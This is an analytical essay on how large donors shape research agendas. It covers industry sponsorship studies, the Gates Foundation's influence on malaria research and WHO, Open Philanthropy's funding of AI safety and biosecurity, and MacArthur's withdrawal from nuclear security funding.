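Existential-risk donors probably have more influence over which questions researchers study than over the answers, so studies of how funders shape research agendas are more relevant to them. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes Alice Fabbri and colleagues' review of 36 articles. Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies tended to favour topics that could lead to products they could sell. Food companies, for example, typically neglected whole diets and paid for research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise.

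Seven more articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies used conferences and committees to promote research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. In the remaining ten articles, researchers described their own experience of industry funding. Their views on how far industry should shape agendas tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

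The internal documents are the strongest evidence here because they show what the sponsors intended. The comparisons of topics show that companies fund different research from other sponsors, but not what the same scientists would have studied with other funding. Interviews are limited because researchers may not notice what has influenced them, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out. The same paper cites studies that disagree about whether industry ties have skewed academic agendas. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, by Graham, Grundy and colleagues, instead describes the bias in agenda-setting as consistently shown.

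### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The economist Kyle Myers has estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated budget constraints. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the target subject. Both effects faded after four to five years.

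Myers also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for grants to estimate how much money would compensate them for changing direction. They would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a qualitatively small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In the final paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth the expense because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

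The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists cared much more about whether a topic was close to their past work than about the size of the grant. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A donor would therefore probably spend much less finding people who already want to work on AI risk than persuading volcanologists to switch to it. Students are also likely to be cheaper to attract than established scientists, because they have less specialised knowledge to abandon.

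The $4 million figure is probably too high for existential-risk research. Biomedical scientists have laboratories and long specialised training, whereas a philosopher can change subject with little new equipment. NIH applicants can also seek grants for projects of their own choosing. A researcher with only one possible funder may change subject for much less money.

A grant can influence research through its terms as well as its topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academics how the size and length of hypothetical grants would change their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not researchers without tenure, more willing to take risks. Most existential-risk nonprofits do not offer tenure, so longer grants alone may not lead to bolder work there. However, people's answers about hypothetical grants may not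 match what they would do with real ones.

### From drug companies to philanthropists

The size of the bias in company-funded drug trials is a poor guide to the size of any bias in research that Moskovitz or Tallinn pays for. A drug company makes money when its drug appears to work, but a philanthropist who believes that AI threatens humanity gains no obvious profit when researchers agree, and has wasted a lot of money if the belief is wrong. The comparison is more relevant to donors who hold shares in AI companies and could profit from a particular answer.

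*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone brings an identity, past experiences and professional interests to research, but that the evidence of harm is strongest for commercial sponsorship and investigators' financial interests. It compares industry sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies interests aligned with the sponsor's. A sincere donor's money can amplify a belief in the same way.

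Industrial selection can occur without a profit motive, because the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model only has to prefer some methods to others. A donor with strong beliefs may well do that. A senior malaria official at the World Health Organization complained of a similar narrowing of research under the Gates Foundation, which had no drug to sell. But the direction of the effect depends on which methods the donor favours, and favouring the more accurate ones brings the field to the truth sooner.

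A trial that counted deaths eventually exposed medicine's mistake about heart drugs, and researchers with industry funding helped to lead the trial. A philanthropist has more reason than a drug company to welcome correction, but is less likely to receive it because existential-risk research lacks that kind of feedback.

The model also differs from philanthropy in that it concerns rival answers to one question, whereas philanthropists often choose between questions. Funding work on AI and not on volcanoes does not give anyone false beliefs about volcanoes, but the choice of topic can worsen the bias Shulman noticed, that people who believe in a risk are the most likely to write about it. Suppose that half of potential researchers think a risk is serious, and that they are three times as likely as the others to enter the field. Then 75% of the people in the field will think the risk is serious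 before anyone has done any research. A donor who funds many more research positions in the field can make their opinion look better supported than it is.

A second philanthropic donor who judges applicants by their publications, staff or reputation will tend to favour groups that the first donor's funding has already made productive, and so will add little diversity to the field.

Donors also have a partial defence under this model, because selection works only if a field starts with a range of approaches. If Campos and Schiff are right that AI safety was already narrow before the large grants, Open Philanthropy had fewer rival groups to pass over, and its influence would lie more in which newcomers it funded. To test this, a researcher would need to know how often Open Philanthropy accepted and renewed comparable groups with different approaches. Outsiders cannot calculate those rates because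 public grant databases list awards but not refusals.

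## Large foundations and the agenda of global health research

Researchers have documented a single donor's influence best in global health. The Gates Foundation, which Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates funded with his Microsoft fortune, became the world's biggest donor for diseases of the poor within a few years of its founding in 2000. By 2008 its influence worried people at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that advises governments on health.

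### The Kochi memorandum

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, wrote a memorandum about the Gates Foundation to the agency's director-general, Margaret Chan. The New York Times obtained it the following February. According to *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008), Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences" and said that its dominance risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views.

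Kochi argued that independent reviews of malaria research proposals were becoming hard to get. Reviewers have to know the subject, and he wrote that many of the leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each member's funding linked to that of others in the group. In his view, this gave each of them an interest in protecting the others' work.

The chance that every reviewer on a panel depends on the same donor grows much faster than the donor's share of the field. Suppose an organiser picks three reviewers at random from all qualified people. If 20% of those people depend on one donor, the chance that all three reviewers do is 0.2³, or under 1%. At 60% it is 22%, and at 90% it is 73%. Real panels are not random, and a grantee can still review honestly, but at the higher shares even a careful organiser will struggle to find a reviewer who doesn't depend on the donor.

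Kochi also complained that the foundation wanted the research it had paid for to become WHO policy. His example was IPTi, in which babies receive an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at routine vaccinations. In early studies it cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected for only a month, the drug in rare cases causes deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. When WHO raised objections, Kochi wrote, it met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it backed. In 2010, WHO recommended IPTi for parts of Africa where resistance was still low enough. That could mean the foundation's scientists were right about the evidence, or that WHO had given in to their persistent pressure.

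Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it second-guessed scientists or held them "captive", and said it encouraged a lot of external review. His reply addresses interference, but Kochi's complaint was that the external reviewers had the same funder. The foundation's conflict-of-interest policy, which *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (2011) describes, doesn't address that complaint either. It requires employees who hold a position at a prospective grantee to disclose it and stay out of the decision, but Kochi was worried about outside scientists.

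The memorandum is weak evidence on its own. McNeil reports no count of shared grants or compromised reviews. Kochi had lost an earlier post at WHO partly because he offended donors, and a spokeswoman for Chan described the memorandum as the view of one department. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right", but believed scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief personally rather than the foundation.

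There is better evidence that the foundation changed which questions malaria researchers studied. In 2007 Melinda Gates called for eradicating malaria, a goal most of the field had been cautious about. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* credits her with helping to start a field-wide shift. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes some of the new priorities in 2010. One was a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria but would not protect the person vaccinated. Scientists funded by the foundation were drawing up the research plan for eradication.

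Such a vaccine makes much more sense if eradication is achievable. Hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within the next few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), and Kochi would have preferred to spend the money on mosquito nets.

### Where the grants went

In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) collected every global health grant they could find on the foundation's websites for the ten years to December 2007. They sorted the grants by the recipient's location and type, the activity and the disease. The 1,094 grants were worth $8.95 billion, and 20 organisations received 65% of the money.

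International bodies such as WHO and the vaccine alliance GAVI received 40% of the foundation's funding. Of the rest, 82% went to organisations in the United States, 13% to those in Europe and other rich countries, and 5% to those in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the diseases occur. Universities in those poorer countries won only 12 of the 231 university grants. The non-profit PATH, based in Seattle like the foundation, received $949 million, and McCoy and colleagues wondered whether such organisations acted more as agents of the foundation than as independent grantees. They also thought the foundation chose grants mainly through personal networks instead of independent peer review, though a list of awards cannot establish that.

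Malaria scientists who held large Gates awards replied in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that the analysis by McCoy and colleagues had "a serious flaw" because it left out organisations that received money through the main grantee. McCoy's team had conceded this omission. GAVI, for example, passes much of its money on to poor countries. The objection matters less for agenda-setting, because the grant holder usually has more say over the research than its partners do.

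McCoy was already a critic of the foundation. He had co-edited the book that contains Global Health Watch's *The Gates Foundation*. That chapter is based partly on interviews with 21 global health experts, all of whom asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Philip Stevens of the International Policy Network dismissed McCoy as an activist. But the grant totals do not depend on McCoy's opinions, and his team offered its spreadsheet to anyone who wanted to check them.

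In an editorial in the same issue, The Lancet urged the foundation to explain its decisions openly, match its grants more closely to the burden of disease and build research capacity in poor countries. The foundation had declined the journal's invitation to respond to McCoy's paper.

### Earmarked money at WHO

WHO funds little research itself, but its recommendations affect which findings governments act on. Its income comes from member states' fees and voluntary contributions from donors, including many of the same governments. According to BMJ Group, which published the 2025 study *Who's leading WHO?*, voluntary contributions make up around nine-tenths of the agency's income, and donors earmark almost all of that money for projects they choose.

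The Gates Foundation gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, almost 60% of it for polio. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, and 0.7% went to strengthening health systems. The foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Its share of the agency's polio eradication funding was far higher, at 56.5% in 2022 and 2023, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

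The foundation contributed $320.9 million to WHO in 2024 (WHO, *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024*, 2025), which was 10.1% of the agency's $3.172 billion in total revenue (WHO, *Audited financial statements 2024*, 2025). None of it went into the two core accounts, which hold the agency's more flexible voluntary money. The United States also put none of its $447.0 million in voluntary contributions into those accounts, while Britain put in 79% of its $239.6 million. Governments can therefore restrict an agency as tightly as a philanthropist does. The 2025 study puts much of the blame on member states, which for four decades have failed to raise their fees in line with WHO's needs.

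The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, and the loss of US funding has made the Gates Foundation the agency's largest single funder, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. In February the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told WHO's board that he wanted "non-dependence on a handful of donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). He hopes membership fees will eventually cover half of the budget.

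WHO will have to replace the Gates Foundation's money because the foundation plans to close in 2045. The foundation's influence may grow before then. It intends to spend $200 billion over its last 20 years, an average of $10 billion a year, and has a record $9 billion budget for 2026, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*.

Some WHO advisers still share a funder, as Kochi's malaria scientists did. A WHO committee on vaccine research met in September 2025, and four contributors to its report, *Report from the World Health Organization's Immunization and Vaccines-related Implementation Research Advisory Committee*, declare support from the Gates Foundation. Two also list other funders. These declarations let readers allow for possible bias, but disclosure doesn't give the committee advisers with no tie to the foundation.

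The foundation also helped to move some of WHO's work elsewhere. In 2007 it gave the University of Washington $105 million to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which would judge which treatments work and rank countries' health systems, both core WHO tasks. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, had worked at WHO and argued that his institute would escape the pressure that member countries put on the agency. WHO increasingly relies on the institute's numbers, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. The institute gained independence from the governments it assesses, but at the start it depended heavily on a donor whose own programmes could be judged using its figures.

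### What the foundation added

The strongest evidence in the Gates Foundation's defense is how little money went to malaria research before it. Drug companies had largely abandoned malaria, and in the late 1990s research spending was as low as $84 million a year, mostly from the United States military and health institutes and from European governments and foundations. The Gates Foundation put about $1.2 billion into the field between 2000 and early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. McCoy and colleagues say that it helped to treble annual spending, which implies a total of about $250 million a year.

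On those figures, the foundation supplied about 60% of the money, and everyone else combined still gave about $100 million a year, slightly more than before. The estimate is crude because it ignores inflation and assumes grants were spent evenly, but it shows no sign that other funders withdrew when the foundation arrived.

Some of the work succeeded. In 2005 the foundation gave PATH $108 million for clinical development of RTS,S, which in 2021 became the first malaria vaccine that WHO recommended for wide use. The foundation also gave GAVI $1.5 billion, half of it earmarked for buying new vaccines. Critics usually object that a foundation so attached to new technology neglects clean water, clinics and other basic needs. McCoy and colleagues found that 42% of the money went to delivering health care or widening access to medicines and other supplies, and they acknowledged that the foundation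 might be filling gaps other funders had left.

Governments might not have chosen a more balanced agenda. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis of 2005 spending by the World Bank, the United States government, the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Together they spent $1,029 for every death from HIV/AIDS and $3 for every death from non-communicable diseases. Both the Gates Foundation and independent experts told Undark (2025) that the foundation could not fill the gap left by cuts in American government funding.

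None of this addresses a narrower complaint about accountability. Sally Stansfield, one of the foundation's first employees, later ran a WHO programme funded by the foundation. In a 2008 report republished by Global Policy Forum, she said she had no doubt that her former colleagues were dedicated to the public interest, but asked what the controls were if they got something wrong. McCoy and colleagues add that the foundation's tax exemptions are a public subsidy, which gives the public some claim to scrutinise it.

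### From malaria to extinction

The mechanism Kochi described probably applies at least as strongly to research on existential risk. The Gates Foundation provided about a fifth of all research and development money for neglected diseases, according to a study that McCoy and colleagues cite, and perhaps 60% of the money for malaria research. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025, but this figure isn't strictly comparable because it excludes other kinds of funding. If 72% of qualified reviewers were Coefficient grantees, a random panel of three would consist entirely of grantees 37% of the time. Formal review may matter less at Coefficient itself, where two people can approve a typical grant, but journals, universities and other funders all need referees.

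Existential-risk researchers also have fewer other funders to apply to if they fall out with the main donor. Malaria scientists could apply to governments and other foundations. Kochi worked for an agency that answered to governments, which may be why he could put his complaint in writing. Few people both know existential-risk research as well as he knew malaria and receive their salary from someone other than the main donor.

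A donor's power over a field depends more on its share of the funding than on its wealth. Good Ventures dominates AI safety funding, but the $1.3 million it gave WHO in 2024 was about 0.04% of the agency's revenue.

Global health research differs from existential-risk research mainly in how researchers discover mistakes. The scientists who argued about IPTi could compare babies who received the drug with babies who did not. If 400 of 1,000 untreated babies caught malaria and 300 of 1,000 treated babies did, the benefit would be clear, whatever the foundation hoped to find.

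Suppose that the chance of human extinction is 0.2% a year and that a research programme cuts it by a quarter, to 0.15%. The chance of surviving ten years is 98.0% without the programme and 98.5% with it. Survival would be only 1.005 times as likely if the programme worked as if it did nothing, so the funder would learn almost nothing from ten years of survival about whether it worked. There is no second world to use as a control group, and nobody would be left to correct the estimate after an extinction.

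Even in health research, a trial can show that a vaccine works, but not whether spending the same money on mosquito nets would have done more good. Kochi's quarrel with the foundation was partly about choices of that kind. Health researchers can at least compare how many deaths each option prevents, whereas existential-risk researchers must rely on indirect indicators, such as how quickly a laboratory identifies a new virus.

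## Which existential risks donors have chosen to fund

Biosecurity researchers have had an argument much like the one Kochi started over malaria. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, of King's College London, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Open Philanthropy's grants were changing which biological dangers her colleagues studied. She was not complaining that the grants biased their findings.

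### Lentzos on extreme biological risks

Biological dangers range from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents to deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy cared most about the few that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, which Lentzos thought were among the least likely. She thought the grants were occupying many of the field's experienced researchers and "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking, scope of inquiry, and policy responses". Because the money went to a few groups in large grants, those groups also gained an outsize voice.

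She also objected to how fast Open Philanthropy had become powerful in international policy, before scholars had examined its effects. The WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention answer to governments, and many governments answer at least loosely to their citizens, but Open Philanthropy answers to neither. If a treaty body let a donor cover its running costs, its officials might find it hard to ignore the donor's priorities.

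This quarrel is partly about how likely terrorists are to cause a pandemic. Lentzos had argued for years that they lack both the skill and the motive, and that even experts struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2017 she criticised Bill Gates for warning about bioterrorists, because she thought such warnings might draw attention away from governments with weapons programmes.

A disagreement about probability can reverse a ranking of risks. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill a billion people, and smaller biological incidents kill 10,000 people a year on average. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, it accounts for 100,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the smaller incidents. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it accounts for 100, a hundredth as many. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between such estimates, so it matters a great deal whose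 estimates a donor funds.

### What effective altruists replied

Effective altruists disagreed about the article. One, a professional adviser to philanthropists who admitted to being biased, thought Lentzos was treating the field as if one topic could gain only at another's expense, when she could have asked Open Philanthropy to also fund work on ordinary biological risks.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on where the extra researchers came from. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a field study extreme risks, and after several years of grants 60 people do. If the donor brought in 40 newcomers, 80 people still work on everything else, but if it moved 40 established researchers, only 40 do. Someone who had talked privately to biosecurity researchers reported that new people had entered the field and some established researchers had switched. The researchers were excited about the new funder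 but wary of the sudden change in what was easiest to get funded. These conversations were confidential, so nobody can check how typical they were.

The philanthropic adviser also thought it contradictory to describe researchers as highly intelligent yet easily swayed by a rich donor. The adviser suggested that if intelligent people had changed direction after hearing Open Philanthropy's reasons, perhaps Lentzos should doubt her own. But intelligent researchers also need salaries, and they can write proposals about extreme pandemics without believing that these are the most urgent problem.

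On accountability, the adviser made the familiar argument that philanthropists can pay for what governments neglect, and added that people not yet born cannot vote. Other funders steer research too, and few people object when a donor with strong views funds climate or poverty research. These are good reasons to want philanthropists involved, but they do not address Lentzos's worry that one of them has become so large so quickly.

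Several participants thought she had a point. One suggested that leading biosecurity researchers probably judged their field's priorities better than a few foundation staff, and proposed surveying them. Another asked whether the insistence on catastrophic risk might leave too little money for more basic research that would eventually help prevent catastrophes. Someone also proposed that Open Philanthropy pay outsiders to study its impact, although this would make the assessors its grantees.

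### How the list of risks shrank

Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey of catastrophic risks listed seven specific dangers that its staff had already looked into. AI was not among them, though the survey mentioned intelligent machines as a conceivable threat. Open Philanthropy later named only two specific dangers on its website as focus areas under catastrophic risks. The table compares the two lists and adds the grant totals that Coefficient Giving has reported, in millions of dollars.

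| Risk | On the 2014 list | Later focus area | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI | No | Yes | 168 | 351 |
| Biosecurity | Yes | Yes | 30 | 65 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | – | – |
| Climate change | Yes | No | – | – |
| Asteroids | Yes | No | – | – |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Yes | No | – | – |
| Antibiotic resistance | Yes | No | – | – |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Yes | No | – | – |

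A dash means that the risk had no focus area of its own in this part of the portfolio, though the organisation may still have made grants for it. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025, so AI grants did not grow at biosecurity's expense.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave reasons for some of these choices. They expected natural catastrophes to be rare because there have been only five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one every 100 million years. That implies a one-in-a-million chance per century, though they would have believed a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. They guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technologies were more dangerous.

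This reasoning counts against funding work on asteroids and volcanoes, but not on nuclear weapons, which are also a human invention. It also did not lead every donor to the same priorities. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made about $10 million of grants in 2011, about nine times the annual budget of FHI or MIRI. Most of that money went to work on climate change, and the fund also supported work on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

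Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) report in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that Open Philanthropy judged AI safety extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

Neglectedness can outweigh large differences in other factors. Coefficient's estimate implied that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, so the same grant would raise AI safety funding by a percentage about 20 times as large as it would for climate. If the two problems were equally important, and the same percentage increase did equal good in each, the AI safety grant would do about 20 times as much good. But the calculation leaves out government and company spending, and it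 becomes less favourable to AI safety as Coefficient's own grants accumulate. A funder that applies neglectedness consistently should therefore keep checking whether its past grants have weakened the case for the next one.

### Who led whom in AI

The ideas behind AI safety came before the large grants. Taillandier and her co-authors drew on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential-risk studies and transhumanism, a movement to change the human condition through technology, and conducted 15 more on AI safety. They describe how Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011. He agreed with many of MIRI's most controversial views, but he did not trust his own intuitions about AI and noticed that few people better placed to judge endorsed the institute.

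He reversed this judgement in 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before, and the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter about AI. In 2011 Karnofsky had counted the lack of expert support against MIRI, but he now concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the dangers than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He may well have been right, since few academics had studied the question. But according to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's investigation consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm about catastrophic risks. That group was less likely to include people who had considered the danger and dismissed it.

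Open Philanthropy followed researchers in choosing AI as a cause, but once it had entered the field, it became harder to separate the donor from the researchers. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle to a group that expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems less hopeless. They name the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, along with Karnofsky himself, as representatives of the new outlook. Karnofsky, the head of the largest funder, was thus a leading advocate of one side in a research dispute.

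Campos and Schiff's chapter, written around 2024, is a narrative review of published writing, with no interviews or new data, so it is more useful for establishing the order of events than for measuring the donor's influence. The new group also had attractions besides money. It did experiments on working AI systems, often with help from the companies that built them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, did much to bring the subject into mainstream academia, according to the chapter.

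After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, interest in AI policy surged, and Open Philanthropy responded by rapidly increasing its grants in that area.

### Studies of the AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang study how the AI safety field produces and spreads its ideas. They examine online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the community's career advice, and then post research on the forums for the next student to read.

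*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture. As a remedy, it proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. The code might help outsiders catch wrong answers, but it would do little to get unfunded questions studied.

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund. They also studied 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, and interviewed people about their work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. She found most of them very earnest. She said the field would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars of philanthropy.

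The study's design gives only limited support to that claim. A team that starts from a donor's grant list will learn much more about the people the donor supported than about those who did similar work without the money. The timing also makes the claim harder to assess, because the Future Fund closed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and Ahmed herself said that the chatbot made many former sceptics suddenly worried about AI. Public attention kept growing after the fund closed, possibly because of ChatGPT, the fund's earlier grants, or other donors.

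Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power in the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. If so, philanthropists may be pulling some researchers away from an agenda that companies had already shaped.

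### Topics and methods within AI safety

Donors can also influence which kinds of AI safety research grow. One disputed case is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this field misguided and attributed the surge to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and "associated grantmakers". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes him and discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's main funder.

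In 2024, the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less sinister explanation for why some academics took up the subject. They wrote that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund, and that the demand for supervisors drew academics in. Donors may therefore have influenced professors by attracting students. Companies had influence too. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. If outside researchers follow DeepMind while grants continue, that would suggest that they take their direction more from companies than from donors.

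The cost of a research method can influence funding as much as opinions of the method do. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a paper based only on computation can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. If a computational paper costs $1,000 and a human study costs $200,000, a million dollars would fund 1,000 computational papers or five human studies. A donor who counts papers will favour computation even if the human studies answer a more important question. The paper also observes that fellowships tend to reproduce the field's existing methods, and urges funders to allow for the higher cost of research with people.

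Donors' judgements probably affect the smallest topics most. Campos and Schiff point out that some promising approaches have at most a few dozen people working on them, and that without early money funders may never discover whether an approach is any good. A donor who declines to support one of these topics can later cite its limited results as a reason to decline again.

### Whether topics grew before or after the grants

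A simple test of whether a donor shaped the research agenda is to compare a topic's growth before and after the donor's first grant. Suppose the number of papers published each year on a topic rose from 10 to 20 in the five years before the grant, and from 20 to 40 in the five years after. The number doubled in both periods, so the grants may have added nothing to the existing trend. If it had stayed at 10 until the first grant and then risen to 40, the case for the donor's influence would be much stronger, though some other event might still explain the rise.

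A small community working on AI risk had formed around MIRI and FHI before Open Philanthropy made its much larger grants. Other academics accepted the subject even later. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them thought of it as "very fringe". Donors probably accelerated work on the topic a great deal, but they did not originate it.

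Biosecurity was already an established field with its own priorities when Open Philanthropy, which ranked the risks differently, began funding it. If Lentzos is right, work on the most extreme risks grew after the grants, and other work lost experienced people. Counting researchers by topic before and after the grants would test both parts of this claim. The count would have to track individuals, because totals don't show whether a researcher switched topics or is new to the field.

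### Persuasion and money

Even a rise in research on a risk that clearly followed the grants could have two explanations. The donor may have convinced researchers that the risk was serious, or may have paid them to work on it regardless of what they believed. Both can influence the same researcher.

There is evidence that people can be persuaded to take AI safety seriously without much money. A computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which concerns how much future people's lives should count. A computer science professor they interviewed had a financial reason not to study AI safety. He said he might study it if he were a better person, but that he would then lose his funding and be unable to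 support so many students. A grant from Open Philanthropy would have removed this existing financial pressure for a researcher in his position.

Researchers who took up a subject because the arguments persuaded them should often have started before they applied for a grant, and should try to continue when it ends. If money was the main attraction, they should drift back to their old topics, as the biomedical scientists in Myers's study did within four to five years. If tenured professors who receive nothing from the donor move towards the same topic at the same rate as grantees, the arguments probably explain most of the shift. An anonymous survey could also ask researchers what they would study with unrestricted money. A large gap between their answers and their current projects would suggest that funding is influencing their choice of topic.

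Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the rationalist forum LessWrong, wrote that his "sense" was that FAR.AI, a technical safety nonprofit, had been quite unhappy with Open Philanthropy. As he understood it, the funder kept pushing FAR.AI away from what it considered important intellectual work and towards recruiting and training new researchers.

This is the second-hand impression of a critic who said in the same comment that his own organisation could not get money from Open Philanthropy. He named nobody at FAR.AI and gave no dates or documents. Without an account from FAR.AI or its funder, the claim remains unconfirmed. Longterm Wiki records a large grant in September 2025, which suggests that any disagreement did not end the relationship, but the grant doesn't show whether FAR.AI changed its plans to get it. The best evidence would be a comparison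 of FAR.AI's original proposals with the projects Open Philanthropy agreed to fund, along with the reasons both sides gave for any changes.

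## When a main donor stops funding a topic

A donor can also change what a field studies by ending its support for a topic. People who work on that topic have to find other funding or work, and researchers elsewhere learn which subjects are risky to build a career on. The harm depends on how much of the money the donor supplied, how much warning it gave and whether anyone else was ready to fund the work.

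### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, had funded research and advocacy on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support at $460 million over three decades, plus another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the later money had the ambitious aim of ending the production and stockpiling of the material that fuels nuclear weapons.

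Alexandra Toma, who had worked for a network of peace and security funders, used the network's data in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) to estimate private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. She put MacArthur's share at about $15 million, or 32%. Inside Philanthropy reported a higher figure, around $20 million a year, which would raise MacArthur's share to 38%.

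The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its strategy in late 2020 and announced in February 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. It "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had set, according to its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. This judgement concerned what its grants could achieve and did not imply that nuclear war had become less likely. A year later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and made nuclear threats.

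The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a three-year programme of final grants, making the last of them in 2022 for projects due to finish in 2024. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers $25.7 million of this. Half of that, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten organisations that the field relied on. The other half went to causes MacArthur had chosen, so the foundation was still setting part of the field's agenda as it left. It gave $5.5 million to bring new kinds of people into the field, $4.3 million to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

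The evaluators interviewed 68 grantees, funders and outside experts. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money, but most still doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought that they or the field were in crisis. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If that was common, the loss of money undid some of what the $5.5 million had paid for.

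The evaluators' summary names no organisation that closed. Rachel Bronson, then president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exit "disruptive" in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, but grantees in the same article also praised MacArthur's staff for guiding them through it and helping some find other funders. Grantees have an interest in saying that losing a grant will hurt, but their accounts agree with the evaluators' finding that the field had less money available by 2024.

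### How much of the nuclear gap others filled

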